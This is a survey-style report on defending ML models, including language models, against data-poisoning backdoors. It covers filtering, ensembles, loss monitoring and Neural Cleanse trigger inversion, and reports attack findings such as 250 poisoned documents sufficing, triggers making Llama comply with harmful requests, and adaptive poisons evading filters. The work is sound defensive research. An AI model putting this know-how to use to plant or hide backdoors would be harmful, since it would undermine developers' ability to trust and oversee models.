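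*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a narrower but firmer result, that if a backdoor planted by poisoning data works, a defender with as many labelled examples as the victim's model had can learn which inputs trigger it. The trigger might be a single word or a style of writing. The attacker relies on ordinary training to teach the model the rule for recognising triggers, and the defender can run the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the victim's model, and the attack fails.

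Kaneko checked this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's accuracy rose together when the key was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

The proof applies only if the defender has examples of inputs labelled as triggered. These might come from a red team or from the investigation of an attack, but a company that only suspects a backdoor has none. The proof also covers only poison that works through its labels, not clean-label attacks that optimise the images themselves. And it concerns working out the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. Ordinary poisoners therefore can't use cryptography to conceal the trigger rule, but the proof doesn't give defenders a way to catch them.

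### Telling a trigger from a natural feature

Filters for training data face another obstacle, unrelated to cryptography. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and kept the label "cat". Models trained on the result tended to classify any picture with an added hat as a cat. Nothing about the doctored pictures is clearly wrong, since cats sometimes wear hats and the labels are correct.

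An attacker may not need to poison the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models. A filter that removes a planted trigger, such as a hat, but keeps the antlers needs some reason to treat them differently. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature. They do not prove this, but they support it with examples that are hard to answer.

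Every filter therefore relies on an assumption, whether or not its designers state it. Activation clustering relies on poisoned examples looking different inside the model. Other defences rely on the trigger being small, or on poisoned examples not improving the model's performance on clean ones. An adaptive attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. MITRE's advice to detect and remove poisoned data would be more useful if it included identifying the assumptions behind the filter.

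Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that is harder to avoid, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature φ as

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

where *g*(*k*) is the average output, on examples with the feature, of models whose training data included exactly *k* other such examples. Strength is thus the effect of one more example. A successful attack has to take the model from no response to a reliable one with fairly few examples, so the trigger must be strong at some point along the way. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger.

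Under this assumption, they proved that the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. The proof also requires that a simple linear formula accurately predict how each training example affects the model's outputs. Solving the problem exactly is infeasible, so they used an approximation and removed the most suspicious tenth of the data. In one test on CIFAR-10, with 1.5% of the images poisoned and mislabelled, accuracy on triggered images rose from 19.9% to 85.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1%.

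The method takes a lot of computation, as each experiment required training 100,000 small models on random subsets of the data. The assumption can also fail. In one test with 5% poison, even half the dataset contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. Smaller subsets solved the problem, but the researchers diagnosed it using a list of the poisoned images, which a real defender wouldn't have.

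### Defences that don't need to find the backdoor

The results on undetectable backdoors concern a defender who must judge a whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask for less. Their defender sees one particular input while the model is running and has to decide whether it is a trigger. They set this up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean model and the distribution of inputs.
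2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that differs from the clean one on the trigger, and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must tell which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win by labelling random inputs with the suspect model, training new models on small batches of them, and taking a vote of those models on the input in question. The backdoor affects so few inputs that most batches contain none of them, so the vote tends to match the answer a clean model would give. The defender flags the input if the suspect model disagrees with the vote.

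This works reliably if and only if ε is small compared with 1/*d*. Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of the given type can label in every possible way. Flexible types of model have a large *d*, so the defence works reliably for them only when the backdoor changes the model's output on very few inputs. Christiano and colleagues show that defenders with limited computing time can still defend any type of model that is efficiently learnable from examples. They also prove that, if certain cryptographic tools for scrambling programs exist, there is no efficient defence for general programs of moderate size. Decision trees are easy to defend because the defender only has to check whether the input ends up on an unusually deep branch.

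The least realistic condition is that the trigger is chosen at random. The attackers in BadNets chose their trigger, a yellow square, themselves, as almost any attacker would. Christiano and colleagues require a random trigger because an attacker who could choose it freely could make the clean and backdoored cases look identical to the defender.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, let the attacker choose the input but assume that the task meets a certain condition. They compare their approach to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds numbers is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, you can pick a random number *u* and have the program compute (*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*). Repeating this with new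 values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program is always wrong about *x* + *y*.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a method for models whose correct answers lie close to a linear function. The defender queries the model at two random points on a line through the suspicious input and extrapolates to estimate the correct answer there, then repeats this and takes the median. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary input, where the model is usually accurate, so the attacker cannot shift the result far. The defender needs no access to the weights and can check the model's average accuracy with a modest sample.

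Their proofs also cover polynomials and some simple yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees. But the defender must know the distribution of inputs, and the basic linear method can multiply small errors by roughly the number of input dimensions. Nobody knows such a simple formula for identifying what a photograph shows or answering a prompt, so the results, which Goldwasser and colleagues call preliminary, do not yet apply to image classifiers or language models.

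A more familiar defence, adding random noise to the input and averaging the model's answers, is unsafe against backdoors. An attacker can corrupt the answers on every input near the target, so the model gets all the noisy copies wrong too. This is a reason to follow MITRE's instruction to test input restoration against attackers who know about it.

### What a vote can guarantee

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a proof for ensembles that applies to neural networks of any size. The method splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and returns the answer with the most votes. It assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so an attacker who adds an example cannot move any of the others to a different part. OWASP's AI Exchange recommends much the same method.

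Each added example can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two votes. An attacker who adds *r* examples can therefore change at most *r* votes and reduce the lead by at most 2*r*. If *n*<sub>c</sub> is the number of votes for the winning answer *c*, the answer is safe when

$$n_c - \max_{c' \neq c} n_{c'} > 2r$$

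The proof holds whatever the poison looks like, including clean-label poison and poison from adaptive attackers. It also covers inputs with triggers, because a stop sign with a yellow square is just another input. If the winning answer leads by more than 2*r* votes on that input, the ensemble would have given the same answer without the *r* poisoned examples. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, add the condition that the trigger must not already fool models trained on clean data.

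Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in their language models. To be safe from 250 added examples, an ensemble's answer must lead by more than 500 votes. An ensemble of 501 models would have to be unanimous, while one of 1,000 models would need a vote of at least 751 to 249. If the attacker alters existing examples instead, the lead must be more than 1,000, because each altered example counts twice: the change removes an example from one part of the training data and may add one to another.

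More models allow a larger lead, but each one has less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The last column shows how many added or removed training examples the ensemble can provably withstand while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
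|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, as under half are correct |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Only the guarantee for handwritten digits exceeds 250. On CIFAR-10, the best guarantee covers nine added images or four altered ones, whereas Turner and colleagues needed about 75 for an effective attack. The guarantees are much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Predictions for half of the CIFAR-10 images then withstand 392 label changes, with an accuracy of 89%. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) improves these guarantees and finds that a few robust models can do better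 than many weak ones. But a backdoor attacker normally changes the images as well, so the label-only guarantees don't apply.

A better algorithm may not improve much on partition voting. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if the conjecture is true and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from their data. Khaddaj and colleagues suggest that such defences lose so much accuracy because models need to learn many features that appear in only a few examples, and a defence that ignores anything so rare must ignore those features too.

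### Ensembles in practice

The kind of ensemble MITRE recommends has no such guarantee, because its models may all be trained on the same data. A single poisoned example could then in principle change every vote, so no lead is large enough to guarantee the result. The models might react differently to the example, but the proof does not guarantee that. In bagging, a common method that trains each model on a random sample of the data, the samples overlap, so one example can reach several models but not necessarily all of them.

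*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) states the general condition that poisoning one item must affect at most one part. Companies could easily break this condition by accident if they download one pre-trained model and fine-tune 50 copies on separate data, because every copy could inherit a backdoor from the download. The vote would then protect them only against poison in their own fine-tuning data.

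Protection in practice can be better than the proven guarantee, since one poisoned example is rarely enough to corrupt a model. Wang and Feizi tested this on a low-resolution version of ImageNet, with a black square as the trigger and wrong labels on the poisoned images. An ensemble of 16 models can never be guaranteed to withstand more than eight changes.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success, one model | Attack success, 16 models |
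|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

The ensemble almost eliminated the faint trigger but did little against the obvious one once the attacker had a few hundred images. Clean accuracy fell from 52.5% to 18.3%, which few users would accept. Computing time was less of a problem. With narrower networks, the 16 models took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large model, although they were several times slower to run.

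*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the guarantees to text generated by language models and tests a real attack on OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters. The attacker controlled 10% of the preference data, the examples of better and worse answers used in fine-tuning, and tried to make the model mention a chosen subject. When the subject was Starbucks, the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time on a single model and 1.6% of the time on an ensemble of 20 models that voted on each token. This is only indirect evidence about backdoors, because an injected subject is not quite the same as a hidden trigger.

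Pretraining is harder, because a guarantee against 250 documents would require at least 501 models, each trained on a small fraction of the corpus. A much smaller ensemble might still help. If 250 documents were spread evenly over three parts, each part would get about 83, fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who knew about the split could plant three times as many.

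## Filtering poisoned training data

Ensembles that use voting to limit the effect of poisoned data lose a lot of accuracy, so most guidance recommends cleaning the data before training. The joint AI data security sheet from the NSA, CISA and partners including Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2025) recommends removing examples that deviate statistically from the rest (anomaly detection). It also recommends sanitising the data by filtering, sampling and normalising it before every round of training, and adding clean data to outnumber any poisoned examples.

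The agencies cite no tests of the first two measures. They admit they cannot prescribe precise methods for web-scale data, and they call filtering "a best-effort endeavor". They would like model providers to support their filtering with evidence such as test results. Most of the published evidence comes from much smaller datasets, and much of it concerns activation clustering and spectral signatures, two methods from 2018 that OWASP's AI Exchange also names.

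### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that a backdoored model gives clean and poisoned inputs the same label for different reasons. It labels a real speed-limit sign as a speed limit because of the features of speed-limit signs, but gives a doctored stop sign the same label because of the features of stop signs plus the sticker. This difference should be visible in the activations, the numbers the model's neurons output as it processes an input.

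Suppose a dataset has 5,000 pictures labelled "bird", and 500 of them are really aeroplanes with a trigger. The defender doesn't know this and proceeds as follows:

1. Train the model on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Run every training picture through the model and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Take one class at a time and compress each picture's activations to about ten numbers, because distances between points mean little when there are thousands of dimensions.
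4. Split the class in two with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns each point to the nearer one, moving the centres until they settle.
5. Judge whether either group is poison.
6. Remove the poison and retrain.

If the clustering works, step 4 separates the 4,500 birds from the 500 aeroplanes. But k-means always produces two groups, even when a class is clean, so step 5 has to test whether the class is poisoned, and Chen and colleagues tried three ways of doing this.

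The simplest test compares the sizes of the groups. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, and at worst 70 to 30. The bird class splits 90 to 10, which a defender would find suspicious if they assume an attacker can poison at most, say, 15% of a class.

Another test uses the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. The score is close to 1 for two tight, distant groups and close to 0 for a single cloud of points split in half. Clean classes scored at most 0.11. Most of the ten poisoned classes scored at least 0.15, but two scored 0.10 and 0.09, so no threshold separated all the poisoned classes from the clean ones.

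The most reliable test was also the slowest. The defender trains a new model without the suspicious group, uses it to label that group, and divides the number of pictures that keep their old label by the number given the most common other label. If 500 pictures were labelled as birds, and the new model labels 5 of them as birds and 450 as aeroplanes, the score is about 0.01. A group that scores below 1 is treated as poisoned. In the experiments, poisoned groups scored 0.13 or less and clean ones scored at least 3.5.

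Instead of retraining from scratch, the defender can relabel the 500 pictures as aeroplanes and continue training on them. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this took 14 passes through the relabelled images, whereas retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

In the original tests, with 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% for the same clustering on raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. It also worked when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to test whether natural variety would cause errors. Unlike earlier defences, it needed no trusted data. Chen and colleagues saw "no obvious way to circumvent" it, although they called for more work on the question. They had tested it only with a large share of the target class poisoned, between 10% and 33%.

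### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also look at the activations of one class at a time, but give each example a score instead of splitting the class in two. The outlier score of example *i* is

$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

where *R*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the example's activations, *R̂* is the average over the class, and *v* is the direction in which the class varies most. If the class contains enough poison, much of its variation is the gap between poisoned and clean examples, so *v* points roughly from one group to the other.

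In the earlier example of 5,000 "birds", if the real birds average 0 along *v* and the aeroplanes average 10, the whole class averages 1. A typical bird then scores (0 − 1)² = 1 and a typical aeroplane scores (10 − 1)² = 81, so the aeroplanes have the highest scores.

The defender has to guess an upper limit for the number of poisoned examples, then removes 1.5 times that number of top-scoring examples and retrains. With a guess of 500, the filter removes 750 pictures, at best all 500 aeroplanes and 250 birds. The defender also doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so has to filter every class the same way. In a dataset of ten such classes, the filter discards 7,500 pictures, at least 7,000 of them clean.

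Tran and colleagues proved that a class's clean and poisoned examples are separable if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on either group's variance in any direction. The guarantee requires the averages to be about 7.7σ apart with 10% poison and about 24.5σ apart with 1%. The method may still work when the groups are closer, but the guarantee is weakest against an attacker who uses little poison.

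In the CIFAR-10 tests, 250 or 500 poisoned images were added to a class of 5,000. The filter usually left ten or fewer of them in the training data. In the worst of the main tests it missed 57 of 250, but those were too few to sustain the backdoor, and the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%.

### Where the separation fails

Both methods assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups inside the trained model. Within a year, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported contrary evidence from tests of spectral signatures on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The filter could remove 135 images and had the advantage of being applied to the class that contained the poison. It found none of the poisoned images in most of the tests and about half of them in one.

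Results for similar triggers can also conflict. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the groups do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. Tran and colleagues had removed most single-pixel poison from the same dataset, so the separation may depend on details of the network and the attack that a defender can't check in advance.

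Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, tested the assumption on software, which varies much more than pictures of birds. They planted a trigger in 6,000 harmless Windows programs, 1% of the training data, so that malware with the same trigger would pass as harmless. They then tried three filters:

- clustering by density, a variation on activation clustering
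- spectral signatures
- isolation forest, a general method for finding rare and unusual points

All three used features of the files instead of activations, so this tested the ideas behind the original methods more than the methods themselves. The table shows the results for a classifier built from decision trees, as percentages of the 6,000 poisoned files and of roughly 300,000 harmless ones.

| Filter | Simpler attack: poison removed | Simpler attack: harmless files removed | Stealthiest attack: poison removed | Stealthiest attack: harmless files removed |
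|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density clustering | 64% | 34% | 27% | 38% |
| Spectral signatures | 16% | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Isolation forest | 100% | 4% | 3% | 3% |

Spectral signatures were no better against either attack than removing files at random, which would discard equal shares of poisoned and harmless files. No filter beat random removal against the stealthiest attack. Harmless programs are so diverse that they form dense clusters of their own, and poisoned files placed among them don't stand out.

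Against the simpler attack, isolation forest raised the share of triggered malware that the classifier caught from 59% to 99%. But the researchers had first cut the data down to the 32 most important features, on the assumption that an attacker would use those. With all the features, the same filter found only about 1% of the poisoned samples. Stealth also made the attack less effective, as the classifier still caught 83% of malware carrying the stealthiest trigger even without a filter.

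Qi and colleagues challenged the assumption directly, again using images. They tested four filters that rely on separation, including two newer ones, SCAn and SPECTRE, with 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each filter removed. A patch is a small mark like the BadNets square, and a blended trigger is a faint image laid over the whole picture.

| Filter | Ordinary patch | Ordinary blended trigger | Adaptive patch | Adaptive blended trigger |
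|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 96.4% | 0% | 6.9% |

After filtering and retraining, the adaptive patch still worked at least 93% of the time and the adaptive blended trigger at least 62%. A model can therefore learn a backdoor without clearly separating the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

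Activation clustering did badly even against attackers who were not trying to evade it. It found none of the poison from two of the six ordinary attacks and about a third from three others. Those figures are averages of three runs, so a third could mean it succeeded in one run and failed in two. A likely reason it did worse than in the original results is that less of the data was poisoned. The 150 poisoned images were about 3% of a class, much less than Chen and colleagues had used.

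The filters still constrain the attacker. When Qi and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images towards 1,000, their adaptive attacks became much easier to detect. Even at 150 images, the researchers could see some separation between poisoned and clean images when they used their knowledge of which were poisoned. A better filter might find it without that knowledge.

### Defences that look for other signs

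Khaddaj and colleagues later described a family of defences that examine how a backdoor affects the model's behaviour. These defences don't rely on the trigger's appearance or on where the poisoned examples sit inside the model. Their own filter, which looks for the strongest feature in the data, takes this approach, but it needs a lot of computation because it involves training many models.

*GradSentry* (2026) is a less compute-intensive filter for language models' fine-tuning data. For each training example, it computes the gradient, which is the change that the example would make to the model's weights. It then measures whether that change is concentrated in a few directions or spread over many. Poisoned examples tend to produce more spread-out changes, and the filter sets its threshold from the distribution of scores across the whole dataset. Because it scores each example separately,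 it doesn't rely on poisoned examples forming a cluster.

*GradSentry* reports good results across several datasets, attacks and amounts of poison. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Computing a gradient for every example can take a lot of memory. An attacker could also try to make poisoned gradients look like clean ones, much as Qi and colleagues did with activations.

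Another defence leaves the poison in the data and interferes with what the model learns from it. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a method that adds the defender's own poison to the data, so that the model learns the attacker's trigger and the defender's as a single backdoor, and then trains the model further to break that backdoor. This substantially lowered attack success rates on several language models. According to the paper, defences for instruction-tuned models, which have learned to follow requests, are underexplored.

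None of these methods settles the problem with malware classifiers. Severi and colleagues left a general defence against their stealthiest attack to future work.

### Adding clean data to outnumber the poison

The advice to add more data assumes that the effect of poison depends on its percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested that assumption in October 2025 with what were then the largest pretraining poisoning experiments. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens.

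The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, making 72 models in total. The trigger phrase made a model write gibberish, and they counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size.

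Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This more than twentyfold dilution made no clear difference to the attack. The runs with half and double the usual text are the most direct test of the advice, because only the amount of clean data changed. They also gave similar results for the same number of poisoned documents.

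Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate. The result was the same for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through the company's public fine-tuning service.

A plausible explanation is that most clean data is unrelated to the backdoor. The model learns what to do after the trigger, and a document without the trigger doesn't train it to unlearn that. The experiments also met OWASP's condition that the poisoned examples be few, and the model still learned the backdoor.

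Extra clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples, which did not create a backdoor on their own. When they added clean examples of the same task and format, fine-tuning produced a reliable backdoor. This happened in language models and an image classifier.

Clarke and colleagues used a toy model to explain why adding clean data can create a backdoor. If every training example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the data doesn't show whether the behaviour depends on the trigger or on something else the examples share. Clean examples resolve this by showing what the model should do when the trigger is absent. A developer who tests a suspicious batch on its own and finds no backdoor could therefore create one by adding the batch to a larger clean dataset.

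Clean data seems to help more when a model trains on it after the poisoned data than when the two are mixed. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted the English-to-German backdoor in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, then trained it on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to explain the differences.

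The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and more complex ones might need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues placed the documents in the training data themselves, so the study doesn't show how easily an outsider could do it. They did not check whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also did not test any filters, or OWASP's suggestion of creating artificial variations of existing examples.

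These gaps limit what the study shows about the danger of poisoning in practice, but they don't make the advice much stronger. Extra data from the open web also gives attackers more places to plant their documents.

### Searching a large corpus for 250 documents

If adding clean data can't dilute the effect of 250 poisoned documents, a filter has to find them. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and if clean documents are about as long, a corpus of 260 billion tokens contains about 155 million documents. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent compared with the filters above, would flag about 155,000 clean documents. Even if it caught every poisoned document, only about one in 620 flagged documents would be poisoned.

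Discarding all the flagged documents automatically would remove only 0.1% of the training text. But an anomaly detector flags whatever is unusual, so the loss would fall disproportionately on text such as that in rare languages or odd formats. Checking the flagged documents by hand, at a minute each, would take one person about 2,600 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. At the same false positive rate, a detector would flag about 6 million clean documents in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

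The filter needn't be perfect, because 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work. If an attacker planted 250, catching 60% of them would bring the number down to 100. But an attacker who expects filtering can plant more, and the filter would need to catch 96% of 2,500 documents to leave the same number.

Poisoned data that isn't disguised may be easy to catch. *Winter Soldier* (2025) ran its own poisoned pretraining data through a standard quality classifier, the kind developers use to discard junk text. The classifier rated every poisoned example as low quality, though the poison was not designed to be stealthy. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues each contained hundreds of random words, so a quality filter would probably catch many of those too. But poison that teaches a model to slant its opinions or run a particular command can read like ordinary text.

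For web-crawled data, the joint sheet suggests that a developer could trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. This check doesn't depend on spotting poison. It could work for popular images, but most original writing appears in only one place and would fail the test. The agencies advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it.

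### Filters for fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for much closer inspection, but recent tests are not encouraging. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones from a set of mathematics problems. The poison was meant to make the model leak private data, which is not the aim of most backdoors. The paper tested three text anomaly detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example.

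Most versions of these filters found no poisoned examples, even though the cutoff was set to flag about as many examples as were poisoned. The best version had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples a filter finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect filter scores 1. Here, 0.378 corresponds to finding somewhat under 40 of the 100 poisoned examples, with more false flags than correct ones.

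Knowing about a poisoning attack may not be enough to stop it. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) presents poisoned fine-tuning data that can survive filtering. It tested six defences, including a baseline that removed 10% of the data at random, in two settings. In the first, the defender is looking for poison but doesn't know what kind. In the second, the defender knows exactly how the attack works and what it is meant to achieve. The second setting is unusually generous, because a real defender would rarely have that information. The paper also tested five more defences on a smaller scale, including four that looked for poison in numerical summaries of each prompt and answer.

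Researchers are still adapting the older filters. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code. Every attack tested on these models had a 100% success rate, even with only 1% of the data poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues' result is a problem for any filter that judges examples one at a time, such as a language model that rates each answer, because an example can be harmless alone but contribute to a backdoor in combination with others. The filters in *Phantom Transfer* compare many examples before deciding what to remove, so they can at least take such combinations into account.

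### Watching the training loss

OWASP also advises developers to monitor training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. In its AI Exchange, it tells them to look for "unexpected loss landscapes" when they train agents. OWASP doesn't explain in either place what a backdoor would look like in the loss.

A rough calculation suggests that poisoned documents would barely change the overall loss. A random word from a vocabulary of 200,000 adds about 12 units of loss (the natural logarithm of 200,000), compared with perhaps 2 for a word of ordinary text. In the 13-billion-parameter model of Souly and colleagues, poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. Even if all of those tokens had been random, the average loss would have risen by only about 0.000016, far less than its normal fluctuations.

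The loss on individual examples is a more promising signal. The AI Exchange lists TRIM, a method that repeatedly trains a model and leaves out the examples that contribute most to the loss. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested a similar idea on Llama-7B with 10,000 training examples, 1% of which were poisoned to teach the model to refuse requests it should have answered. But removing the half of the data with the highest loss eliminated 48% of the poison, about what random removal would achieve.

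According to the paper, the poisoned examples did not keep a high loss because refusing is easier to learn than writing a proper answer. The same could be true of many backdoors, since a trigger that reliably predicts the answer is easy to learn. This was one experiment with one kind of poison, so it doesn't rule out other ways of using the loss, and it did not test the overall loss curve that OWASP tells developers to watch. Watching that curve takes almost no effort and may reveal crude sabotage, but a normal-looking curve is not evidence that the data is clean.

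## Testing a finished model for a hidden trigger

A company that downloads a finished model usually can't filter the training data, but it can follow MITRE's advice to test the model for backdoor triggers. Guessing the trigger is impractical because it could be any small pattern in an image or any phrase in a prompt.

Researchers have had more success with trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for the trigger. It has found many of the backdoors that researchers plant in experiments, especially in image classifiers with small, fixed triggers. Theorists have proved that some backdoors are undetectable, so no search can catch them all.

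### How Neural Cleanse finds a trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is based on the idea that a backdoor lets a small change move any input into one class. An attacker would have to repaint much of each picture to make a clean traffic-sign classifier label every sign "speed limit", whereas a small yellow square was enough in the backdoored BadNets network. The defender can therefore work out how large a change is needed to move inputs into each class, and look for a class that requires a much smaller change than the others.

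The defender must have the weights and some clean images. The method describes a possible trigger with a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask *m*, which sets how strongly to apply them at each pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. Stamping the trigger on an image *x* gives

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

For each class *y*<sub>t</sub>, the method then looks for the mask and pattern that solve

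$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over the clean images. The loss ℓ is small when the model *f* puts the stamped images in class *y*<sub>t</sub>. The second term, |*m*|, is the sum of the mask's values, so it penalises large triggers. The search works much like training, except that it adjusts the trigger and leaves the model's weights alone. It also adjusts λ, the weight on size, so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the clean images.

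A model with ten classes produces ten masks. Suppose their sizes are 95, 100, 105, 98, 102, 110, 90, 101, 99 and 20. To decide whether 20 is abnormally small, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation:

1. Find the median size, which is 99.5.
2. Find each mask's distance from the median.
3. Take the median of those distances, which is 3.5. This is the median absolute deviation.
4. Multiply it by 1.4826 to get 5.19. The factor makes the result comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve.
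5. Divide each mask's distance by 5.19 to get its anomaly index.

| Mask size | 95 | 100 | 105 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 90 | 101 | 99 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from median | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 79.5 |
| Anomaly index | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.02 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 15.3 |

The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Here it flags only the class with the mask of 20. The class with the mask of 110 also has an index just above 2, but its mask is larger than the median. The method would have wrongly flagged the class with the mask of 90 if that mask had been 89.

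The median is a better reference point than the average because one extreme value hardly affects it. In this example, the mask of 20 pulls the average down to 92 and raises the standard deviation to 24.5. That puts the mask only 2.9 standard deviations from the average, although it is obviously different from the rest.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. In two of the backdoored models, the method also flagged classes that the backdoor did not target, with 23 in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes and one in another. These errors matter less than flagging a clean model, because those two models did have backdoors.

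The triggers that the search found worked at least 97.5% of the time. In the four models with BadNets-style backdoors, they looked roughly like the attacker's trigger and appeared in the same place. In the other two models, the attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, and the search found a different pattern elsewhere in the image, between a sixth and an eleventh of the trigger's size. Neural Cleanse can therefore detect a backdoor without recovering the attacker's trigger.

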